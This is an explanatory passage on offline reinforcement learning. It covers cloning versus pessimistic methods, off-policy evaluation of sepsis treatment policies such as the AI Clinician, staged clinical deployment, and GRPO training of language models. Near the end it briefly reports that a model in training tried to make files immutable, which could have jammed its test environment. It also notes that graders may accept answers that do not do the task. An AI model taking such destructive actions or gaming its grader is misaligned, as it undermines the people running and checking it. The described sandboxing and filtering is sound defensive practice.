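Copying the log, also known as behavioural cloning, needs no value estimates and so has no extrapolation error in them. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared it with pessimistic offline learning in tasks where no run can return more than 1. Let N be the number of logged steps, S the number of states, H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, and C the coverage ratio from the previous section, with the optimal policy as the target. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two methods lose at most

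copying: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

With a million steps, 100 states, γ = 0.99 and perfect expert data (C = 1), the bound is 0.01 for copying and 0.11 for offline learning. If C rises to 1.01, the bound for copying becomes 0.51, while the bound for offline learning stays near 0.11. More data would reduce the bound for offline learning, but the bound for copying would never fall below 0.5.

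These are worst-case limits for simplified algorithms, and Kumar and colleagues use them to identify situations where offline learning should do better:

- **Different starting points.** Even if the expert acted perfectly, C exceeds 1 when the deployed robot starts from places that are rarer in the log.
- **Few critical states.** A robot arm can approach an object in many ways but must grasp it precisely. Rewards help the learner find good enough actions elsewhere, whereas copying gains nothing from this freedom.
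- **Noisy data with good coverage.** Under an additional coverage condition, the loss from offline learning grows with √H, while the loss from copying an expert grows with H.
- **Useful pieces of bad runs.** Bootstrapping can join them into a complete route, as described earlier, which copying cannot do.

With perfect expert data and no other structure in the task, Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than copying.

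Copying only the highest-scoring runs can help with mixed data, but it discards useful parts of failed runs. Another compromise is to estimate the behaviour policy's values and improve on that policy once. Kumar and colleagues show that a single improvement can be too little on long tasks when good actions are rare in the data.

Tests of the theory used CQL in simulated robot-arm tasks with several stages. They compared success rates over three seeds, with the same amount of data for every method.

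| Task | Copying, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The noisy data included failed attempts, from which CQL could learn what to avoid. Collecting such failures on a physical arm could damage it.

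The advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. Trained on human demonstrations of opening a door with a simulated hand, copying succeeded 86.3% of the time and tuned CQL 79.1%. In a medium-sized maze, tuned CQL succeeded 55.9% of the time and copying 53.2%. Its lead grew when the expert data had more varied starting points, with tuned CQL at 67.0% and copying at 55.2%. In a large maze, both methods almost always failed.

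### Limits other than the value estimates

The methods above are mostly designed to improve value estimates. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked whether performance depends more on other parts of the process. They separately varied the amount of data for the value function and the policy in 15,488 training runs across eight environments.

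How the learner turned values into a policy often mattered more than how it learned the values. An imitation penalty roughly matched or beat weighted copying in 15 of 16 settings. When both used IQL's value estimates on a simulated walker with exploratory data, weighted copying scored 99 and the penalty scored 191.

Weighted copying can only mix logged actions, whereas the penalty lets the policy move slightly beyond them if the value estimates are higher there. With a large α, weighted copying also relies on very few examples, since a step with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e².

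Unfamiliar states were another important limit. In one experiment, policies trained offline with IQL on six tasks continued learning online, and their actions were compared with an expert's. In many cases, the extra training brought a policy's actions closer to the expert's only in states the policy itself visited, not in states from the original dataset. Offline training had apparently already achieved what it could on the logged states, but the policies did poorly in other states.

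Better coverage can reduce this problem. Park and colleagues collected data from experts with varying amounts of noise in their actions, and policies learned from the noisier data generally performed better. They recommend prioritizing coverage over the quality of the logged actions, especially around states that a good policy would visit. On a real machine, this conflicts with the need to avoid harmful exploration.

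### Long tasks

More data may not help if a task requires many steps. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four simulated tasks, about 1,000 times as many as usual. A robot arm had to arrange eight cubes in one task and solve puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons in two others, and a humanoid had to cross a giant maze in the fourth. To remove other difficulties, the researchers gave the learners data with good coverage, and exact positions instead of camera images.

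None of four standard methods, including IQL and one with an imitation penalty, solved all four tasks. They all failed completely on the task with eight cubes, and their scores on the other tasks often levelled off well below 100%. They generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons. Networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, did not solve all four tasks either.

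Park and colleagues attribute much of this to bootstrapping over long horizons, and tested the explanation with a simulated combination lock. At each position the learner must choose the correct one of two actions, and a mistake sends it back to the start. They compared a learner that bootstrapped after every step with one that added up 64 actual rewards before bootstrapping, on locks with 256 to 4,096 positions.

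On a lock with 4,096 positions, a value estimate at the start depends on about 4,096 successive bootstraps for the one-step learner and 64 for the 64-step learner. If each bootstrap adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total errors are about 41 and 0.64. In the experiment, the one-step learner's values were much less accurate, its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer.

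Park and colleagues also proposed SHARSA, which divides a task into shorter stretches. An imitation policy generates several subgoals, a value function picks the best, and another imitation policy chooses the actions to reach it. SHARSA and a variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered all of them.

A learner that adds up many logged rewards can miss a better combination of actions. Suppose a task has two successive choices, and two logged runs pass through the same state between them. One run earns 5 and then 0, and the other earns 2 and then 4. One-step bootstrapping combines the 5 with the 4 and values the better first choice at 9. A learner that adds up each run's rewards compares 5 with 6 and picks the worse first choice. SHARSA therefore assumes that logged behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information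 Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways in which shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the optimal policy, but leaves open for which tasks and datasets the technique is safe.

### Tuning without live trials

Every method above has at least one setting that can make it fail. In the doorway example, the imitation penalty works only when α is between about 7.2 and 83, and CQL works only when α is below about 1.07. A designer can calculate these limits because the example gives the true returns, but a real log doesn't contain returns for actions missing from the data.

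Testing each setting on the real machine would show which works best, but it would defeat the purpose of learning offline. Suppose a team compares five penalties and four learning rates, with three random seeds for each combination. That makes 60 policies, and 20 test drives per policy would require 1,200 drives, many of them by bad policies. Kumar and colleagues cite Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who found that copying the recorded behavior is preferable when only a few live tests are possible.

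Seemingly minor implementation choices can affect performance. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) tested alternative implementations of IQL, and five of them lowered its total return by 14.4% to 17.2%. These included using a different policy learning rate, setting a high τ and not rescaling rewards.

Error on held-out data is an unreliable basis for choosing a value function, though a team could use it to choose a model in supervised learning. A low error means only that the value estimates agree with their targets, which may be wrong. On the combination lock, the two learners had similar errors against their own targets, but one had much worse value estimates.

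Kumar and colleagues instead looked for warning signs during training. If CQL's estimates became extremely negative, they treated this as overfitting and randomly switched off 40% of the units in each layer of the value network. If the estimates were stable, they used a different adjustment to help the network represent more detail. This raised the success rate in the medium-sized maze from 20.8% to 55.9% without any live trials, though they acknowledge it doesn't solve every tuning problem. Teams can also estimate each candidate's performance from the log.

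Published scores can hide the difficulty of finding good settings. In their main comparison, Park and colleagues (2024) tuned the policy settings separately for each combination of task, method and amount of data. Their results show what each method can achieve with good settings, but a hospital or factory would still have to find those settings.

### Moving from offline to online learning

Learning on the real machine can also start from a policy trained offline. Performance often drops when live training begins, partly because pessimism has made the value estimates too low. Suppose CQL estimates −3 for driving at 0.4, which actually returns 6. The robot then tries a new route with a return of 1 and correctly raises its estimate for that route to 1. The new route now looks better, so the robot chooses it over driving at 0.4 until it relearns the value of driving at 0.4.

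Cal-QL, which Mitsuhiko Nakamoto and colleagues proposed in 2023, prevents this by limiting pessimism: it stops lowering an action's estimated value once the estimate reaches the value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. In the doorway the limit is 4.4, so the robot would have no reason to prefer a route with a return of 1.

Another cause is the sudden change in data. If the learner trains only on new experience, its network may lose accurate estimates for situations that appear mainly in the log. In RLPD, also from 2023, Philip Ball and colleagues draw half of each training batch from the log and half from new experience. They also normalise the activations inside the value network, which limits how large its estimates for unfamiliar actions can become. RLPD skips offline training, so its policy is untrained when live training starts and its early actions may be harmful.

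In 2024, Zhiyuan Zhou and colleagues found that a short warm-up could make the old data unnecessary. They run the offline policy unchanged for a few thousand steps and store the results. The learner then continues with an ordinary online algorithm, without the old data or any pessimism. The stored steps help it adjust its value estimates to the states it now visits. But the offline policy has to be safe enough to run during the warm-up, and removing pessimism afterwards allows risky exploration again.

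### Collecting data at the edge of coverage

A pessimistic policy is also poor at gathering the data that would make pessimism unnecessary. If the coffee robot always drives at 0.4, it never discovers whether 0.5 is better. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train a policy before deployment to visit situations at the edge of what the existing data cover, where new data are informative but uncertainty is still moderate. The policy stays fixed while it collects data, which engineers use for later training.

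The simplest reward for this would pay the robot for being in states with the desired level of uncertainty. The robot could then go to the nearest such state and park there, collecting almost the same observation again and again. Roknilamouki and colleagues reward movement instead. If U(s) is the uncertainty at s, U* the desired level and Δ the step from s to the next state, the added reward is

p(s) (∇U · Δ) + q(s) (W∇U · Δ)

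where p(s) = tanh(U* − U(s)) and q(s) = 1 − |p(s)|. The gradient ∇U points towards greater uncertainty, and W turns it sideways, so that it points along the edge. The p term pays the robot for moving towards the desired level from either side, and the q term pays it for moving along that level.

Suppose U* is 2 and uncertainty U rises by 1 per metre. In a familiar place where U = 0, a 0.1-metre step towards the edge earns a reward of about 0.096, and a sideways step earns at most 0.004. At the edge, a step along it in the chosen direction earns 0.1. At U = 3, a step further out incurs a penalty of about 0.076.

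The first term is almost potential-based, so its rewards nearly cancel over a loop. The second is deliberately not potential-based, so that the robot gets a net reward for circling. The robot circles to collect data, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled because of a mistake in the reward.

The experiments used a simulated point robot on a flat surface and five random seeds. With no other task, the robot circled the uncertain region and rarely made unsafe moves. A robot with the simpler reward stayed around one part of the edge. When the researchers added a goal, the first robot circled before going to the goal near the end of the time limit, while the robot with the simpler reward went almost straight there.

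Roknilamouki and colleagues specified the uncertainty by hand, as a smooth hill, so the test doesn't show what happens when a neural network estimates it from data. They measured where the robot went but didn't test whether the data it collected improved a later policy. The reward also isn't a hard limit, so the robot may cross the edge if the main task offers enough reward on the other side.

On a flat surface, the edge is a curve and the robot can follow it in only two directions. A robot arm with six joints can move along the edge in many directions, and a fixed W may keep it on one small loop. Roknilamouki and colleagues suggest training a policy that can follow different choices of W and switching between them during deployment, but they have not tested this.

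## Judging a policy from logged data before it is deployed

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. This is a different task from learning a policy from logs. Suppose a hospital has trained a treatment policy on old records. The learning algorithm provides its own estimate of the policy's value, but such estimates tend to be too high, and the hospital can't test the policy on patients because a bad one could kill them.

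The evaluation should use records that were not used in training. Even then, picking the candidate with the highest estimate reintroduces some upward bias. If the estimates for 60 equally good policies have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate will be about 12 points too high on average.

### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling multiplies the importance ratios ρ along each patient's record and uses the product as a weight:

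V_IS = (1/N) Σ wG, where w = ρ₀ρ₁…ρ_T

The sum covers all N patients, and G is each patient's return. If the ratios are correct and the records cover the policy, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many datasets equals the policy's true value, although the estimate from any single dataset can be far off.

Suppose doctors chose at random between two treatments at each of ten steps, while the target policy always picks a particular one. A patient's record matches the policy at all ten steps with probability 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so about ten of 10,000 patients match. Each of them has a weight of 1,024, and everyone else has a weight of zero.

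If 80% of patients would survive under the target policy, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. If twelve patients match and ten of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 102%. With 20 steps instead of ten, the chance that even one of the 10,000 records matches is only about 1%.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. In the example, it gives the survival rate among the matching patients, which can't exceed 100%. The standard deviation falls to about 13 points. The estimate is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of matching records grows.

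The per-decision form uses the fact that a reward cannot depend on later actions. It weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

V_PD = (1/N) Σ Σₜ γᵗ (ρ₀…ρₜ) rₜ

In the example, about 5,000 patients count towards the first reward, with a weight of 2, and about 2,500 towards the second, with a weight of 4. The estimate remains unbiased and usually has lower variance. This helps in diabetes, where a policy can earn a reward at every step for keeping blood sugar in range, but not when the only reward is for survival at the end.

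Real records can be just as uninformative. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, evaluated a learned policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients. The possible values ran from −100 to 100, but the unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

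### Estimating values and correcting them

Fitted Q evaluation avoids importance ratios by estimating the target policy's Q values. It repeatedly fits Q(s,a) to the targets

r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

where the sum covers the actions a′ and the Q on the right comes from the previous round. The method resembles Q-learning, but it averages over the target policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. The policy's estimated value is then the average over the patients' starting states.

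In the ten-step example, the method can join the beginning of one record to the end of another, so about 5,000 patients inform the estimate at every step and its variance is much lower. However, its bias can be large if the recorded state omits something relevant or the network is inaccurate for rarely used treatments. Because the method bootstraps, its estimates can also diverge.

A stable estimate can still be misleading. When Gottesman and colleagues calculated their policy's value from a learned model of patients, the result varied little between random splits of the data. But it was about 70, while saving every patient would have given only about 50 at the usual length of stay.

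Doubly robust estimation starts with estimated Q values and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V_DR = (1/N) Σ { V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ (ρ₀…ρₜ) [ rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) ] }

Here Q̂ is the estimate and V̂ is its average over the target policy's actions. The term in square brackets measures the error in Q̂ at one step.

Suppose there is a single decision, doctors treat half of their patients at random, and the target policy treats everyone. 80% of treated patients survive, but Q̂ predicts 70%. Each treated patient has a weight of 2, so the average correction is 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10 points, which raises the estimate to the correct 80%. Suppose the hospital also wrongly believes that doctors treat only 40% of patients, which makes each weight 2.5. Importance sampling alone would then estimate a survival rate of 100%, while the doubly robust estimate would be 82.5%.

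The estimate is correct on average if either the Q values or the ratios are correct. If both are wrong, some error remains. Long horizons are still a problem. In the ten-step example, the standard deviation is about 13 points even with perfect Q values, because the random part of each matching patient's outcome is multiplied by 1,024.

### Four assumptions

Evaluation, like learning, needs good coverage. Suppose 70% of patients are mildly ill, never receive a drug, and survive in 95% of cases. The other 30% are severely ill and always receive the drug, and half of them survive. If the severely ill patients did not receive it, 20% of them would survive. A policy of never giving the drug would therefore lower overall survival from 81.5% to 72.5%.

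Weighted importance sampling estimates this policy's survival rate at 95%, because only the mildly ill patients received treatment that matches it. Ordinary importance sampling gives 66.5%, because the severely ill patients add nothing to the total but still count in the denominator, N. Ordinary importance sampling is biased low whenever coverage is missing and returns can't be negative. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the misleadingly high estimated value of withholding treatment from critical patients as one reason for not using off-policy evaluation for sepsis.

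The ratios also require the probability that a doctor would have chosen each treatment. A website that randomises its pages can log this probability, but hospital records contain only the choice, so analysts have to estimate it. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) stresses how much the quality of the evaluation depends on this estimate. If the true probability is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.45 at each of ten steps, the weight is 2.9 times its correct value. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that all records share, but not one that affects only the sickest patients.

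Analysts often cap the ratios to keep a few records from dominating. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a system for planning sepsis treatment, estimates doctors' probabilities by logistic regression and caps each step's ratio at 10. Capping lowers the variance but adds bias, and the product of the capped ratios over ten steps can still reach ten billion.

Hidden confounding is harder to deal with. It occurs when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors can see that half of their patients are sicker, but nobody records it. The treatment raises survival by ten percentage points in both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the sicker patients.

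| Patients | Share treated | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse condition | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Better condition | 20% | 95% | 85% |
| All, as recorded | 50% | 67% | 78% |

In the records, treatment appears to lower survival by 11 points, but treating everyone would give a survival rate of 77.5%, compared with 67.5% for treating no one. The analysts' estimate that doctors treat 50% of patients is exactly right given what the records contain, so neither checking the ratios nor collecting more of the same data would reveal or remove the error.

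Analysts cannot tell from statistics alone whether the records contain every such cause, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians what information guides their decisions. Compressing the data can also remove a cause. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first one on only 26% of treatments.

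Finally, the evaluation applies to the environment that produced the records. A hospital may have changed its drugs, staff or admission rules since then. Gazi and colleagues note that digital health technology can change enough within a few years to alter both the variables and the relationships between them.

### High-confidence lower bounds

In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published a way to calculate a value that a new policy will exceed with a chosen probability. Their method takes each patient's weighted return wG, which must not be negative, and caps it at c. Since capping can only lower the average, a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. If every patient has the same cap, the bound is

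Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / N) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

where Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the capped returns. If the assumptions hold, the true value is above this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The analyst has to choose c without looking at the records used for the bound.

In the ten-step example, let c be 1,024, δ be 0.05 and the estimated survival rate be 0.8. With 10,000 patients, the bound is 0.8 − 0.78 − 0.88 = −0.86. This bound is true but useless, since a survival rate can't be negative. With a million patients, the bound rises to 0.71.

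The bound still holds when coverage is poor, because poor coverage makes ordinary importance sampling err on the low side, but hidden confounding invalidates it. In the example of the unrecorded condition, data from a million patients would give a 95% lower bound of about 77.7% on survival if no one is treated, ten points above the true rate. More data would only make hospital managers more confident in the wrong answer. Wrong action probabilities can also invalidate the bound, and it doesn't apply to a hospital whose patients or practices have changed.

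Thomas and colleagues also proposed approximate bounds that need far less data. One uses bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the records. This works poorly when only a few records carry weight. If ten patients match the policy and all survive, weighted importance sampling estimates 100% survival on every resample that contains any of them, so the bound is also 100%. But even if the true survival rate were 80%, ten such patients would all survive about 11% of the time.

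### The AI Clinician

Doctors give sepsis patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about the right doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a treatment policy by combining bootstrapping with weighted importance sampling.

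The system, called the AI Clinician, learned from records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. Komorowski and colleagues divided the records into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to assign each patient to one of 750 states at each step. The policy could choose from 25 combinations of doses. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. To keep the policy close to treatments that doctors used, the researchers excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times.

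The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician from different samples of 80% of the records, evaluated each on the remaining 20%, and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound on its estimated value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, where the records covered only deaths in hospital. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the AI Clinician recommended.

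Ignoring discounting, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Such a large effect is a reason for caution, since Komorowski and colleagues noted that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed. Imperial College London nevertheless announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system "made more reliable treatment decisions than human doctors".

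About 25 of 500 lower bounds at the 95% level will be too high by chance, and choosing the highest bound favours those. The separate test data remove this advantage, but they don't remove hidden confounding, because doctors in the other hospitals also respond to signs that nobody records.

Komorowski and colleagues also tried to keep records from dropping out of the evaluation. They assumed that the policy follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and picks one of the other 24 dose combinations 1% of the time. But if doctors chose the recommended combination and another one equally often, a step with the recommended one still gets about 2,400 times the weight of a step with the other. A few patients can therefore dominate the estimate.

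### Criticisms and replies

Gottesman and colleagues studied a policy similar to the AI Clinician, trained on records from the same Boston database. They released their analysis several months before the AI Clinician paper was published, and Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal co-authored both. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because such patients often died despite aggressive treatment and the data contained almost no cases without it. Under one weighted estimator, never treating anyone scored higher than both the doctors' decisions and the learned policy.

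They also tested the argument that a policy must be good if patients fare best when their doses match its recommendations. Plots of mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses had the same U shape for the learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. One reason is that sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. Another is that most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so even random recommendations looked much like no treatment.

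In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to a similar result in the AI Clinician study itself, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the evaluation counted every death against the doctors but gave almost no weight to difficult cases in which the AI Clinician would have recommended different treatment.

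Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within one step, and the record may then make it look as if a patient with normal pressure needed the drug. They built their own version with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients. Its estimated value was well above the doctors', but it recommended no treatment for one patient during many hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

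In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the reconstruction used a different model and only patients who had received both treatments, and that one patient is weak evidence. These objections to the reconstruction are fair. They also explained that the estimate for giving no drugs covers only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have learned simply to withhold treatment, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

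This explains why the no-drug policy scored so well, but it doesn't rule out the same problem in the AI Clinician's score. Patients whose treatment matches its advice might be unusually healthy even if some received drugs. Counting the patients who account for most of the weight in that score, and checking how ill they were, would give better evidence.

The reply also reported that simulated patients under the doctors' policy had a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is a good check of the model for the treatments doctors gave, but it doesn't test it for other treatments. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that their estimator and its confidence interval could be biased. They described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

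Later evaluations have similar limits. In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), a successor called AI Clinician II scored higher than the doctors under three estimators, including weighted importance sampling and a doubly robust method. The agreement among the estimators is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be, because a confounder missing from the records can bias all three estimates.

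An average can also hide poor advice for some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used weighted importance sampling to evaluate a different model on 6,928 patients. Overall, the model's estimated value was 2.97 points above the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.61. But it was 1.43 points below theirs where the viable treatments varied most, which is where doctors are most likely to want advice. That deficit could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant.

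### Staged deployment

A hospital can check a policy for some dangers before using it on current patients. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. Testing a policy against such hazards can find recommendations that doctors already recognise as dangerous, without estimating the policy's value.

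The next stage is shadow mode, in which the policy runs on current patients' data but the doctors treating them don't see its advice. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for such a study. According to MedPath's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study*, the investigators showed batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians. This let the investigators develop the connection to live hospital records and check the algorithm's safety on current British patients.

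Shadow mode can detect broken data feeds, unfamiliar patients and absurd doses. If reviewers find no dangerous recommendations among 300 independent ones, the true rate of dangerous recommendations is probably below 1%. But shadow mode can't show what the policy's treatment would have done. If the policy recommends less fluid in the morning and the doctor gives more, the patient's condition at noon reflects the doctor's choice. The recorded outcomes are still off-policy data, with the same risk of hidden confounding.

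The XP2 study was designed to show the AI Clinician's advice in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. No trial showing that the system improves survival appears to have been published.

Once doctors can see a policy's advice, patients receive the treatments the doctors choose, which may differ from those of the policy that analysts evaluated. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with 228 physicians and six deliberately complex written cases. A panel of five experts had rated the possible treatments. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation. Always following the recommendation would have produced an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time, so evaluating the recommendations alone would have badly underestimated how well physicians did with them. The improvement over unaided physicians was not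 statistically significant, and the study involved no real patients.

A small randomised trial is the first stage that can measure the effect of the advice on patients. Because the advice is assigned at random, unrecorded illness doesn't differ systematically between the groups, and the assignment probabilities are known exactly. The trial can detect frequent harm, large effects and changes in doctors' behaviour.

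A trial of a few hundred patients will usually miss a realistic effect on survival. Clinical Trials Arena reports a 301-patient trial of an AI tool that gives doctors feedback on their sepsis care. Compliance with a treatment guideline was 82.9% with the tool and 70.1% without it, but 30-day mortality did not change significantly. With about 150 patients per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to about 9%. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 17%, a trial needs about 5,200 patients in total.

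Expanding to more hospitals provides these numbers of patients and can reveal rarer harm. If a policy seriously injures one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 patients are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Recognising that the policy caused the injury may take many more. Hospitals can join in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a widely deployed sepsis prediction model that detected only 33% of cases in an independent validation, so wide use alone is not evidence that a system works. Monitoring also has to continue after expansion, because patients and treatments change. If engineers retrain the policy on the new data, they create a different target policy, whose effect the earlier trial did not directly measure.

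## The three obstacles in the training of language models

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on a piece of code in seconds, whereas a hospital may have to wait 90 days to find out whether a treatment worked. Companies therefore train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic graders. Failed attempts do little harm, and the model can repeat a task as often as the available computing power allows, much as in a simulator. The three obstacles still arise: the model may stop trying different approaches, its training data may come from a policy slightly different from the one being trained, and the grader may accept an answer that doesn't do the task.

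### Learning from groups of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used so far, the state is the question plus the text written up to that point, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

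The most common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, the grader gives each a score rᵢ, and the algorithm calculates an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. The group mean replaces the value network that older methods needed to determine whether a result was better than expected.

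If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

When the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that eight answers all get the same score is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is below 1% if p is 0.5, but 43% if p is 0.1 and 92% if p is 0.01. The method therefore learns most from questions the model solves about half the time and, as in other sparse-reward problems, very little from those it almost never solves.

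DAPO, a variant that Qiying Yu and colleagues published in 2025, discards groups with identical scores and samples more questions until the batch is full. In their step-by-step comparison on AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, this change raised the score from 42% to 50%. The filtering makes better use of each batch but doesn't produce correct answers to questions the model never solves.

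### Entropy collapse

GRPO has no separate mechanism for exploration. The model tries different answers only because it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The usual measure of this variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum covers all possible next tokens. If a model chooses between two approaches with equal probability, H is 0.69. If it chooses one of them 99% of the time, H is 0.06.

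Training tends to lower entropy because it makes successful answers more likely, and these are often answers that were already likely. This loss of variety is known as entropy collapse. Suppose approach A solves 60% of the questions and approach B solves 50%, including some that A can't solve, and the model can't predict which questions need B. Training shifts probability towards A. Once the model uses B in only 1% of its answers, a group of eight answers has a 7.7% chance of including B, so training rarely reveals where B would have worked.

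Ganqu Cui and colleagues measured it in 2025 on eleven models. Without any measure to preserve entropy, about three quarters of both the entropy loss and the improvement in performance came in the first twelfth of training. They found that performance R followed entropy closely:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and data. When H reaches zero, performance levels off at b − a, and further training brings no improvement. The formula is a fit to experiments, not a law, and it describes training in which nobody intervenes.

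*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a more extreme case. A model with 14 billion parameters had to repair real software bugs and received a reward only if the tests passed. Within 30 steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens, but training continued without an error message.

The next version added a penalty for moving away from the original model and a safeguard proposed by Cui and colleagues, which excludes from each update a few tokens that are both likely and highly rewarded, since these lower entropy most. This run did not collapse. After further changes, a later version remained stable for 146 steps. The safeguards kept its attempts varied, but too few succeeded. Only about 5% passed any test, and the model solved essentially no more bugs than at the start.

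Exploration can also do damage when a model runs commands. The logs of these experiments contained attempts to make files immutable, which could have jammed the test environment. Verma cut the environment off from the internet and recommends a command filter, which serves the same purpose as the shields used in robotics.

### New solutions or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. They usually test this by measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.

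The two views predict different results as k grows. Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate is 10.5% before training and 45% after it. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model's average rises only to 50%.

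In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many comparisons. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a trained model with 32 billion parameters did better than its untrained version with one attempt, but the untrained version led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. They also gave a trained and an untrained model 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The untrained model solved every problem the trained one solved, plus four more. They concluded that training had concentrated the model on solutions it could already reach.

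One objection is that a correct answer after a thousand attempts may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained model stayed ahead on AIME at every number of attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, which introduces its own errors.

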